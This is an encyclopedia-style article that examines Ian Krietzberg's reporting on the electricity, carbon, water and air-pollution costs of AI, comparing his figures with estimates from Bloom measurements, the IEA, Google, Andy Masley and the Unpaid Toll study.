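# Ian Krietzberg's reporting on the energy and environmental costs of AI

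## Krietzberg's reporting and his argument about AI and the climate

Ian Krietzberg is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) for the newsletter publisher Puck. He was previously a staff writer on technology and trending news at the financial site TheStreet, according to the former journalism dean Chris Roush in *Puck hires Krietzberg to cover artificial intelligence*, and then editor-in-chief of The Deep View, a daily AI newsletter, until May 2025. He announced his move to Puck on 3 June 2025 and writes a twice-weekly newsletter there, The Hidden Layer. On his website, he says his aim is "sussing out what's real in a world of synthetic hype". He asks whether there is evidence for a claim, and "the conversation can start and stop there", he said in an interview excerpted in Roush's *Krietzberg on approaching the AI beat with skepticism* (2026).

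Krietzberg writes repeatedly about AI's energy use and pollution. *Here's The Steep, Invisible Cost Of Using AI Models Like ChatGPT*, an article for TheStreet dated 18 June 2023, is an early and full statement of his argument. The Blue Mountain Eagle, an Oregon newspaper, also ran it. His later pieces covered air pollution and nuclear power.

### Training, inference and carbon

The article concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. An LLM is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has 175 billion parameters. Training is the computation that sets the parameters before anyone uses the model, and inference is the computation that answers each user's request.

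Both run on electricity, which utilities measure in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kilowatt-hour is what a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour. The most powerful AI chip of early 2025 could draw up to 1,000 watts, about as much as a toaster. The average US household used 886 kWh a month in 2021.

*Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body with 32 member countries, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 42.4 million kWh, roughly what 4,000 average American households use in a year. OpenAI trained the model for about 14 weeks on 25,000 chips, which could draw around 22 megawatts together with the other equipment and the cooling. The IEA assumed an average load of 84 percent. By its order-of-magnitude estimate, training 283 large models developed since 2020 used about 0.1 percent of the electricity that data centers consumed over the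 period. Inference, the process of answering a question, uses far less energy each time than training but recurs with every question. The energy it uses grows with the size of the model, the length of the question and answer, and the amount of "thinking" the model does before it responds.

The emissions from electricity use equal the energy used multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity, which is the greenhouse gas released per kilowatt-hour. Krietzberg reports that Bloom, an openly published language model, used 914 kWh over 18 days, with a carbon footprint of 340 kg. That works out to about 372 grams per kilowatt-hour. On a cleaner grid, at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same computation would have produced about 46 kg.

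### The argument of June 2023

Krietzberg starts with testimony from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the company was working on tools that "one day could address some of humanity's biggest challenges", including climate change and cancer. Krietzberg responds in his own voice that LLMs "are not the right solution" and are "actually part of the problem".

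Krietzberg takes his premises from Sasha Luccioni, who researches AI's environmental footprint. She told him that AI has many uses that help the climate, such as detecting forest fires from satellite data, and that the models suited to this work are "small neural networks" with a relatively small carbon footprint. LLMs need far more computing, she said, and "don't really have a positive climate side". She concluded that the good done by the small models is "kind of being voided" by the resources the large ones use.

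She also objected to how companies were using LLMs. They used to have different models for different jobs, which made sense to her, but by 2023, she said, everyone was plugging an LLM into everything "just because it's trendy". She expected energy use to rise as a result.

Supporting the claim that large models' emissions void the savings from small models requires comparing the emissions that small models save with those that large models cause. The article gives no figure for the savings. For the emissions of large models, it relies on data about Bloom and a rough outside estimate of ChatGPT's electricity use by the Danish data scientist Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen. The only other research it cites is a study of data centers' water consumption. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

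These sources are less independent of one another than they look. Luccioni worked on the Bloom study, and Ludvigsen based his calculation on Bloom too, so all the article's evidence on electricity comes from one model, which was not ChatGPT. Bloom is also a product of Hugging Face, the AI company that employs Luccioni and hosts openly available models of all sizes. Krietzberg calls her "a leading researcher in ethical AI" but doesn't mention her employer. This information would have been useful to readers, though it doesn't make her wrong.

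One good interview can establish that a qualified specialist holds a view and why. Krietzberg's was enough to support his report that outsiders could estimate ChatGPT's footprint only loosely, but not the unqualified statement about LLMs and the climate. OpenAI's silence is not evidence either way. The statement needed more support because nobody in the article argues that Altman might have been right or compares savings with costs, a comparison that had to come from later work.

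### What AI could save, and which AI

The IEA supplied the most prominent estimate in 2025. *AI and climate change*, a summary from its work on the subject, calculated that wide adoption of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That is four times the emissions the agency expects from all data centers that year in its main projection, and three times those in its high-growth projection. For example, better control of heating and air conditioning can save around 10 percent of a building's energy, better routes and driving make vehicles 5 to 10 percent more efficient, and a better fuel mix makes cement production over 2 percent more efficient.

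The 1,400 million tonnes are only a potential reduction, and the IEA adds that there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure adoption, so the estimate is weaker evidence against the claim that AI's benefits are being voided than it first appears. The barriers include missing data and a shortage of digital skills. Some savings could also be lost, for instance if self-driving cars draw passengers away from public transport. Even the full amount would not be enough. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's finding that the cuts could be far larger than data centers' emissions and still "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change". In 2026 the IEA put the possible energy savings from well-documented uses at 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, again on the condition that the barriers are overcome. Data centers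 are already causing emissions through the electricity they use, whether or not that happens.

A second difficulty with using the IEA's figure against Luccioni is that it covers AI in general, while her point was about LLMs. None of the building, vehicle and cement examples obviously requires a chatbot. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the energy analyst Ketan Joshi collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions and sorted them by the type of AI involved. The claims came from eight sources, including two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report and several publications by Microsoft and Google. He classed 150 as involving "traditional" AI, such as prediction and image recognition. The other four concerned general-purpose generative tools like ChatGPT, and all of them came from a 2023 Microsoft playbook, so none came from the IEA. He found no case in which a general-purpose generative tool had led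 to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

The study supports Luccioni's contrast, as does David Rolnick, co-founder of the non-profit Climate Change AI. Joshi quotes him as saying that the systems that help the climate are mostly not the power-hungry ones, and that society could have the first kind without the second. The study still calls for some care. e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing* notes that campaign groups including Beyond Fossil Fuels commissioned it. Joshi also counted claims, not tonnes, so a large saving counts the same as a trivial one. A more serious problem is that he classed narrow generative tools as "traditional", giving the example of a chatbot trained only on the reports of the UN's climate panel. Such a chatbot is a language model with a climate use, so some of the 150 may be what Luccioni said hardly exists.

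Joshi's other finding is a problem for Luccioni's side of the argument too. Only 26 percent of the claims cited published academic work, and 36 percent cited nothing. Google, for example, compared the footprint of a tool that maps rooftops for solar panels with 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions. That figure included all the emissions the panels avoided, whether or not the tool had affected their installation. The "great potential" that Luccioni saw in small models is plausible, and researchers have measured it in some cases, but much of the public case for it has little evidence behind it.

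### How large a part of the problem

The IEA estimates that the electricity used by all data centers causes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, or 0.5 percent of the world's emissions from burning fuel. AI accounts for only part of that. For AI alone, Joshi cites an estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao of between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes in 2025. The trend matters more than the current size, because data centers are among the few sectors, along with road transport and aviation, whose emissions the IEA expects to grow up to 2030.

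The blogger Andy Masley rejects the framing altogether. In *What's the full hidden climate cost*, he argues that using ChatGPT is more likely to lower a person's emissions than to raise them, because almost anything else an American might do with the time emits more. This may well be true of an evening of typed questions, but only if the chatbot replaces the other activity. Masley's argument also concerns personal habits, while Krietzberg asked whether the technology helps or hurts overall.

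Krietzberg's thesis, as he worded it in 2023, is partly right. LLMs add a growing amount to emissions, so it is fair to call them "part of the problem" if that isn't taken to mean a large part. His claim that they have no positive climate side is too strong as a general statement, and Luccioni's own "don't really" was less absolute. The evidence supports the narrower claim that general-purpose chatbots have yet to produce a large, verified climate benefit. The evidence doesn't refute Altman, who was talking about "one day", because Krietzberg was writing about the ChatGPT of 2023 and the IEA's figure of 1,400 million tonnes excludes any breakthrough that AI might bring about.

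### One model for every task

Luccioni's complaint about using one big model for everything has held up better than the rest. The IEA took much the same position in 2025, writing that "the right model for the right task" will have a large effect on how much energy AI uses. Luccioni was one of that report's reviewers, as were employees of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. All else being equal, a larger model needs more computation to answer the same question. The agency calls reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, "extremely inefficient" for looking up facts or summarizing a text. In *Your AI prompts could have a hidden environmental cost*, Luccioni has since repeated to CTV News that a model built for one task is often much smaller and does that task just as well.

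The size of the gap depends on what one compares. Joshi reproduces scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI worldwide in 2030. Those are totals, so they reflect how much people use chatbots as well as how much energy each answer takes. The IEA reports in its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that within generative AI, a single request to make a video, reason through a problem or run an agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer.

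In the article, she said of large models, "You can't make them go faster," except by upgrading or adding chips. That is out of date, because software has since helped a good deal. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model so that each answer activates only about 5 percent of it, and a model's full size has therefore become a poor guide to how much energy an answer uses. New chips helped too. By the IEA's figures, two successive generations made the same computation nearly three times as efficient. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, and a simple text query now typically takes less electricity than running a television for the same length of time.

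Total consumption still rose, as Luccioni had predicted. Data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, and those focused on AI used 50 percent more. Economists call this pattern Jevons' paradox. When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that the total grows. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) applied the idea to the debate over AI and the climate in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They write that much of the debate has focused on direct impacts, such as the energy and water that data centers use.

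## Estimating the electricity and carbon of ChatGPT from outside

Nobody outside OpenAI can measure ChatGPT's electricity use directly. ChatGPT runs on closed models, and the company does not publish their size, hardware or location. In a June 2023 article carried by the Blue Mountain Eagle, Krietzberg called estimating the carbon footprint of such models "a near impossibility". The figures he reported are based on Bloom, an open model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3.

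### What the Bloom figures measure

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, measured the electricity Bloom used while answering users' requests. They ran it on a rented Google machine with 16 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of AI's computation. The machine used 914 kWh to answer 230,768 requests, or 3.96 watt-hours (Wh) each, enough to run a toaster for 14 seconds. Emissions were 340 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a single measure for the warming effect of different greenhouse gases, or about 1.5 grams per request.

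The researchers estimated that roughly 75 percent of this electricity went to keeping the model loaded in memory rather than answering requests. Even in ten-minute periods with almost no requests, the machine used about 0.28 kWh, a steady draw of 1.7 kilowatts. Its average draw over the whole period was about 2.2 kilowatts.

A per-request figure therefore depends heavily on traffic. Bloom received an average of 558 requests an hour, so about 3 of the 4 Wh were each request's share of the standing load, and about 1 Wh was the extra electricity used to answer it. If that extra electricity stayed the same, the figure would be 7 Wh with half as many requests and about 1.25 Wh with ten times as many.

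A busy service can also process many requests together in a batch, so that they share the chips' work. Bloom handled its requests one at a time, and its GPUs drew 78 to 171 watts each out of a possible 400. On the other hand, the 914 kWh covers only the GPUs, the ordinary processors and the memory, not cooling or the rest of the building.

Estimates for training depend just as much on what is counted. The GPUs that trained Bloom used 433,196 kWh, about as much as 109 million requests would use at the measured rate, and that electricity caused 24.7 tonnes of emissions. Luccioni and her co-authors then added 14.6 tonnes for idle equipment, cooling and networks, and 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing the hardware. This brought the total to 50.5 tonnes, about twice the emissions from the GPUs' electricity alone.

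### Ludvigsen's range for January 2023

Ludvigsen's article, which Riyo Analytics reposted as *ChatGPT's electricity consumption* (2023), multiplies three numbers: visits to ChatGPT, questions per visit and electricity per question. For the visits he had an outside estimate of 590 million in January 2023. For the questions he tried 1, 5 and 10 per visit, and for the electricity he tried 50, 75 and 100 percent of Bloom's 3.96 Wh. The combinations give nine possible totals, in millions of kWh:

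| Questions per visit | 1.98 Wh each | 2.97 Wh each | 3.96 Wh each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 17.5 | 23.4 |

Krietzberg reported the two extremes, 1.2 and 23.4 million kWh. They equal the monthly use of about 1,350 and 26,400 average US households.

The top of the range is twenty times the bottom because one assumption varies tenfold and another twofold. The tenfold variation is in the number of questions per visit, which Ludvigsen based on little more than anecdotes from people who told him they used ChatGPT a lot. The twofold variation reflects his guess that ChatGPT's heavier traffic made batching possible. That correction was sensible, since even one question per visit would mean about 790,000 questions an hour, but he had no data on how much batching saved or how long ChatGPT's answers were. The true figure could fall outside the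 range, and he warned of "great uncertainties".

Krietzberg reported none of these assumptions except the comparison with Bloom, so his readers couldn't tell that most of the spread came from not knowing how many questions people asked.

The xcorr blog post *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2023) estimated the amount of text instead of the number of questions. It multiplied ChatGPT's billion visits in February 2023 by a guess of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per visit, for a total of a trillion.

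Ludvigsen's conclusion that using ChatGPT consumes more electricity over time than training it is more reliable than his range of estimates. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1.29 million kWh, so on his figures one month of use took 0.9 to 18 times as much electricity as training. Even if each question used a tenth of his lowest estimate, use would have overtaken training within a year at January's traffic.

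### From electricity to carbon

Ludvigsen did not convert this range into emissions. He would have needed to know how many GPUs ran in each region, because carbon intensity varies so much between grids. The French grid that powered Bloom's training emitted 57 grams per kWh, while the American grid that powered its answers emitted 394. (At 394 grams, 914 kWh comes to 360 kg, slightly more than the published 340.) GPT-3's training used three times as much electricity as Bloom's, on a grid that emitted 429 grams per kWh, and caused twenty times the emissions.

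If ChatGPT's electricity could have come from a grid emitting anywhere from 57 to 429 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, Ludvigsen's range becomes 67 to 10,000 tonnes of CO2e for the month. The top of that range is about 150 times the bottom, compared with 20 times for his electricity estimate. Before he had traffic figures, he had estimated emissions of 24 kg a day by assuming that the whole service ran on 16 GPUs. The bottom of the new range is about 90 times as much per day.

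### Google's measurement

Two years after Krietzberg's article, Google published a measurement of the electricity used by its AI assistant, Gemini. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), all Google employees, took readings from the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini. They added the electricity used by idle reserve machines, cooling and power conversion, then divided by the number of prompts. They report 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025. The AI chips account for 0.14 Wh of that, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06, and idle machines and overhead for about 0.02 each. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centers would have given 0.10 Wh.

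To get the median of 0.24 Wh, the team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models, and reported the average for the one that served the middle prompt. Energy-intensive prompts to other models barely affect the result. The researchers chose this method because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort a plain average. That makes sense for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts won't give Gemini's total consumption. The figure also excludes training, data storage, networks outside Google, the user's own device, and images and video.

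Google's figure of 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt is market-based, which means it credits the company for clean power it has bought. On that basis, Google's electricity emitted 94 grams per kWh in 2024. The location-based figure, which reflects the grids the data centers actually use, was 345 grams per kWh. At that rate, the same prompt comes to about 0.09 grams.

Krietzberg has given a reason to prefer the higher figure. In *How AI will shape the future of energy*, published in The Deep View in April 2025, Krietzberg (2025) argued that renewable power used by AI data centers is not available to reduce everyone else's emissions. If so, crediting a company for its renewable purchases understates the effect of a prompt.

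Two other figures for text questions are close to Google's. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, an outside estimate from 2025, gives roughly 0.3 Wh for a typical question to GPT-4o, then a common ChatGPT model. In June 2025, Altman gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT prompt but did not explain what he had counted, so his number adds little evidence.

Judged by these three figures, Bloom's 3.96 Wh is 12 to 17 times too high for an ordinary text question in 2025, and Ludvigsen's most favorable assumption, 1.98 Wh, is 6 to 8 times too high. Bloom's carbon estimate, 1.5 grams, is about 16 times Google's location-based figure and about 50 times its market-based one.

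None of this proves that the estimates were wrong for January 2023. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, twice Bloom's figure. Epoch AI attributes the gap between its estimate of 0.3 Wh and an older, widely repeated one of 3 Wh partly to better models and chips, and partly to the older estimate assuming too much text. The difference therefore reflects both progress and error, and nobody can tell how much each contributed without OpenAI's data from 2023.

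The old figures could even be too low for some current uses of AI. If a video or an agent's task takes a hundred times the energy of a simple text answer, which is the low end of the IEA's range, it uses about 24 Wh, as much as six Bloom requests. Outsiders still have to guess how much energy closed models use. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) proposes a method for inferring a model's hardware, and roughly its energy use, from how long it takes to produce each token.

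### One prompt and the total

Masley mainly objects that these numbers are too small for anyone to worry about when using a chatbot. He starts from 0.3 Wh per prompt and raises it to 0.5 to cover training, on the basis that training takes about 40 percent of AI's energy use in the United States. He then assumes that American data centers' electricity is 48 percent more carbon-intensive than average, adds 4 percent for making the chips, and gets 0.28 grams of CO2 per prompt. The average American emits about 200,000 times that in a day, so it would take 2,000 prompts to add 1 percent to a day's emissions.

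He is right about text questions, with or without the newer figures. At Bloom's 1.5 grams per question, a person would still need to ask nearly 400 questions to add 1 percent to a day's emissions. His conclusion is less certain for heavy users of agents. If an agent task takes a thousand times the energy of a text answer, which is within the IEA's range, two tasks a day would add 1 percent and twenty would add 10 percent.

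The usual reply is that total demand is rising anyway, and the evidence for this is good. According to the IEA, data centers used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kWh) in 2024 and 485 in 2025. Their use grew 17 percent, while electricity demand as a whole grew 3 percent (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center, puts US data centers at 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity.

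This reply doesn't contradict Masley, who treats AI's overall impact as "a separate conversation". A tiny amount per prompt is compatible with a large total, because there are so many prompts and because data centers also train models, run agents and do much work unrelated to AI. ChatGPT was a small part of the total in 2023. Ludvigsen's highest figure, sustained for a year, comes to 0.28 TWh, less than a thousandth of what data centers used in 2024.

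In April 2025, Krietzberg took account of both points. He wrote that AI's share of demand and emissions "might not be enormous", but that AI was adding demand faster than clean power could meet it. This position is easier to defend than his unqualified 2023 statement that LLMs are part of the problem, because he identifies the source of the harm.

### How reliable the forecasts are

In the same issue, Krietzberg reported that the IEA's main projection for data centers worldwide was 925 TWh in 2030, with a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035. The IEA now projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity, so its main projection has barely changed. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* recounts an earlier IEA forecast that data centers, AI and cryptocurrency together could double their electricity consumption by 2026, to about as much as Japan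 uses. The agency now expects data centers alone to reach roughly that level around 2030. The two forecasts cover different things, and the earlier one described only a possibility, but growth has been slower than many readers will have expected from it.

Forecasts for the United States differ more. Smith and colleagues expect 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. They note that the IEA's 2025 projection for 2030 was about 430 TWh, although its method was broadly similar. The research institute EPRI gives a range of 9 to 17 percent in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), 60 percent above its previous scenarios.

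Overestimates have a long history in this field. Arman Shehabi, one of the Berkeley researchers, recalls in CoBank's *Data center energy use will spike in the next three years* that data centers' electricity use had doubled by around 2005, and that people feared data centers would use more than half of all electricity within 20 years. Twenty years later, the American share is around 5 percent.

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey thinks the same mistake is possible again. In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (2026), he warns that developers may file several grid connection requests for the same data center, leading utilities to count it more than once. He also co-wrote the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), which found no rapid growth in national energy demand in recent years, despite regional differences. National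 growth has since become easier to see. In *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), the IEA expects US electricity consumption to rise by close to 2 percent in 2026, with data centers among the leading causes.

The Berkeley team avoids the problem of duplicate requests by starting from shipments of chips and servers, but those figures are unstable too. Between editions of the market data the team bought, forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half while forecasts of revenue rose, as the market moved toward fewer, more powerful chips. The team's estimate of 2024 consumption was also at the low end of the range it had published two years earlier.

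Their 2030 forecast changes most with the assumptions about how heavily the servers that answer users' requests will be used and how much power they will draw while idle. Raising both from 20 to 30 percent of the maximum adds 133 TWh, an increase of more than a fifth.

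## Water, air pollution and nuclear safety

The harm from water consumption and air pollution depends on where the data centers and power plants are, whereas carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Krietzberg covered these local problems separately: water in June 2023, air pollution in December 2024 and nuclear safety in November 2025.

### The water used to train GPT-3

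Many data centers cool their chips by evaporating water. In the June 2023 article that the Blue Mountain Eagle carried, Krietzberg quoted an estimate that training GPT-3 in Microsoft's US data centers "can directly consume 700,000 liters of clean freshwater". The same work in Microsoft's Asian data centers would have taken three times as much. He also wrote that the average American household uses about 1,135 liters a day, but didn't work out the comparison. At that rate, 700,000 liters would last one household about 20 months, which isn't much for a model behind a service with 100 million monthly users. The comparison slightly understates the data center's impact, because a household sends most of its water back down the drain, while a cooling system evaporates it.

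The estimate comes from *Making AI Less Thirsty*, a study by Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and co-authors. Masley explains their formula in *I might have found the specific way*: it multiplies the electricity a job uses by the water needed per kilowatt-hour. Some of that water evaporates on site, in the data center's cooling system, and power plants consume the rest while generating the electricity. The study's US average for on-site water works out to 0.55 liters per kWh. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1.29 million kWh, so the on-site total is about 710,000 liters, which matches Krietzberg's figure apart from rounding.

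Generating the electricity takes far more water, 3.142 liters per kWh on average in the US. Including it brings the researchers' total for GPT-3 to 5.4 million liters, or about 13 years of one household's use. Two months before Krietzberg's article, Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, had said in The Markup's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023) that the 700,000 liters left out this water. Krietzberg kept the word "directly" in his quotation but didn't explain it, so his readers learned of only about an eighth of the total.

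The larger figure includes water that evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, a debatable choice that the researchers disclose. Masley objects that most of those reservoirs would exist even without data centers. He estimates that this evaporation makes up about half of the water consumed at the power plant for the average American kilowatt-hour. Leaving it out would cut the total for GPT-3 to about 3 million liters.

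### A bottle of water per prompt

Krietzberg gave no figure for the water used in answering questions. The study estimated that answering 10 to 50 questions uses half a liter, or 10 to 50 milliliters (ml) per question. It assumed about 4 Wh per question, almost the same as Luccioni and her co-authors measured for Bloom. At average US rates of water use, that comes to around 15 ml per question, of which 2.2 ml evaporates in the data center.

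The Washington Post made a much higher number famous in September 2024, when it used a calculation by Ren to report that GPT-4 consumed a bottle of water to write a 100-word email. Late that year, Ren told Science News for its article *Generative AI is an energy hog* that the 2023 estimate had been too low by a factor of four.

The email figure was based on 140 Wh of electricity, 35 times the earlier 4 Wh. Ren did not publish his method, but Masley has a plausible reconstruction. Ren said in a podcast that he estimated GPT-4's energy use from smaller models, and that two emails took as much energy as driving a Tesla for a mile, or about 137 Wh per email. Masley thinks Ren started from Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters that would have needed about 5.1 Wh per email. GPT-4 was rumored to have 1.8 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many, and 26 times 5.1 Wh is 133 Wh.

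Masley argues that the scaling was a mistake. According to the same rumors, GPT-4 activates only about 280 billion parameters at a time, which would make the multiplier 4 instead of 26. Masley adds that the measurements for the smaller model came from a test setup much less efficient than a commercial service. He concludes that the bottle-of-water estimate was 50 to 250 times too high. The top of that range is shaky because he gets it by multiplying errors that he admits are not fully independent.

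Ren no longer defends the bottle figure for current chatbots. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Masley said that current models probably use about thirty times less. Ren's own figure, which he emailed to Masley, is about 15 ml, including roughly 5 ml in the data center. That is back within the range he published in 2023. He is still more worried than Masley about AI's total water use.

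David Patterson, a Google engineer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, was among the experts who disputed such estimates in late 2024. He told Science News that he didn't understand the science behind them and that an accurate answer would require working closely with a company like Google. He was right that accuracy required this, but outsiders could hardly work closely with companies that withheld the data.

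Google has since reported that its median Gemini prompt uses 0.26 ml of water on site and 0.24 Wh of electricity. Putting that electricity figure into the researchers' formula gives 0.13 ml on site and about 0.9 ml in total. The on-site result is within a factor of two of Google's, which suggests that most of the error in the researchers' estimate came from guessing the electricity use.

Goldman (2026) describes "tremendous confusion" about how much water AI data centers need in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*. Luccioni, who had by then left Hugging Face to co-found the Sustainable AI Group, told Goldman that a data center wastes either "a ton of water" or "a ton of energy". Evaporative cooling needs constant refilling, while a closed loop reuses its water but takes more electricity to chill it. A company can therefore report using less water on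 site while power plants elsewhere consume more water and pollute more.

### From electricity to deaths and dollars

On 15 December 2024, Krietzberg posted a link to an issue of The Deep View about the public health cost of AI, with the comment "It's severe". In *The public health crisis of AI*, he reported on work by researchers at UC Riverside and Caltech. His figures come from *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which Ren co-authored.

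Han and colleagues multiply the electricity that data centers use in each region by the amount of fine particles, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides that the region's power plants emit per kilowatt-hour. They then use a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to estimate how the pollutants spread and how much they raise pollutant concentrations in each county. Sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides can travel hundreds of miles and turn into more fine particles on the way.

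The model then uses epidemiological research and each county's population to estimate the deaths, asthma symptoms, lost workdays and other harms caused by the higher concentrations. Researchers know of no safe level of fine particles, so even a tiny increase across millions of people produces deaths in the model. Finally, the model assigns a dollar value to each harm and adds them up. For 2023, the total comes to about $16 million per death. In calculations of this kind, most of the cost is the value assigned to early deaths, not medical spending.

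The researchers revised the study in October 2025, so there are two sets of results:

| Year and scenario | Version | Electricity (TWh) | Deaths | Health cost (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | December 2024 | 152 | 360 | 5.6 |
| 2030, lowest demand | December 2024 | 196 | 490–510 | 8.3–8.7 |
| 2030, highest demand | December 2024 | 519 | 1,210–1,270 | 20.5–21.5 |
| 2023 | October 2025 | 176 | 433 | 6.7 |
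| 2028, low growth | October 2025 | 325 | 705 | 11.7 |
| 2028, high growth | October 2025 | 580 | 1,262 | 20.9 |

Krietzberg reported a cost of $5.6 billion for 2023. For 2030, he reported about 1,300 deaths, 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and a cost of more than $20 billion. He copied the numbers correctly and said the study had not yet been peer reviewed, but he did not say that the 2030 figures came from the highest of five demand forecasts. The other four gave costs between $8.3 billion and $16.7 billion. Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI* gives a range of 940 to 1,590 deaths, which reflects differences between health models but not uncertainty about demand.

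Smith and colleagues now expect American data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, a quarter more than the study's highest forecast, the 519 TWh behind Krietzberg's figures. That forecast works out at about 4 cents of health cost per kilowatt-hour, so 649 TWh would mean about $26 billion in health costs. At the same rate, a typical Gemini text prompt would have a health cost of about a thousandth of a cent.

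A bigger problem is that Krietzberg introduced the findings as the result of demand for AI, by which he said he largely meant LLMs and generative AI. The totals cover nearly everything that data centers do, and in 2023 much of that had nothing to do with chatbots. The study's first title encouraged this reading because it referred to the public health impact "of AI". The October 2025 title replaced that phrase with "of Data Centers".

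The study does estimate one cost specific to AI. Training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 would cause $0.23 million of health damage at a data center in Oregon and $2.5 million at one in Iowa, where the damage would exceed the cost of the electricity. Krietzberg repeated the comparison with 10,000 round trips by car between Los Angeles and New York, and he mentioned that it depended on location. Even the Iowa figure is less than a two-thousandth of the health damage the study attributes to all US data centers in 2023.

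### A small national harm and some large local ones

The revised study adds the diesel generators that data centers keep for power cuts. The generators in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, cause an estimated $220 million to $300 million of damage a year. Han and colleagues assumed that the generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow. The state's figure for 2023 was about 7 percent, which would lower the damage to between $155 million and $210 million.

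Masley thinks the study is easy to misread. He accepts that data centers can cause serious local pollution, but he doesn't expect them to become a significant national problem. By the figures he uses, outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year, and the 1,300 deaths in the study's high forecast would be about 1.6 percent of that. Han and colleagues instead compared the 1,300 with the number of deaths from asthma, which makes it look larger because it would equal more than a third of them. The comparison is also odd, since about half of the deaths from fine particles are cardiovascular.

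The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In the October 2025 version, Han and colleagues write that the impact "may be modest at the national level" but is concentrated in certain places. The cost per household in the worst-affected county is about 200 times that in the least affected, and the ten worst-affected counties all have incomes below the national median. Several are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centers across the state line. Those counties get the pollution without the tax revenue. A company can lower its market-based emissions by buying wind power somewhere else, but that doesn't help these counties.

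Masley likewise suspects that the main harm comes from distant coal plants. Power plants account for over 90 percent of the health cost in the revised figures for 2023, which supports his view. Krietzberg had written in his newsletter that AI's demand for power was keeping old coal plants open past their planned retirement.

Virginia Commonwealth University research described by News From The States found a similar pattern near the data centers themselves. The centers produce a very small but growing share of the region's most harmful emissions, with significant effects on some neighborhoods in Loudoun and Prince William counties. Nationally, economist Nicholas Muller's analysis of around 2,800 data centers put their environmental and health costs at $25 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. His estimate is harder to compare because it includes climate damage, which Han and colleagues leave out.

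Krietzberg's example of the study's findings in "the real world" was Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI had built a large data center. The Southern Environmental Law Center told the EPA in August 2024 that xAI had installed about 18 gas turbines there. In November, the law center said that there were now more turbines, that they had no permit and that they emitted formaldehyde and other chemicals. It has since joined others in suing the company, according to NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid*, which calls the site a top polluter in the historically Black neighborhood of Boxtown.

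Memphis is a strong case, and Masley also treats it as the clearest local failure. But it is a poor illustration of *The Unpaid Toll*, which models grid power and backup generators, whereas xAI was running turbines on site for everyday power. The study also leaves out chemicals that cause cancer directly, such as formaldehyde. People living beside the turbines therefore face a risk that the $20 billion does not include and that a national average would hide anyway. "Severe" is a fair word for what may happen to them, but it overstates the study's findings on AI's effect on the health of the whole country.

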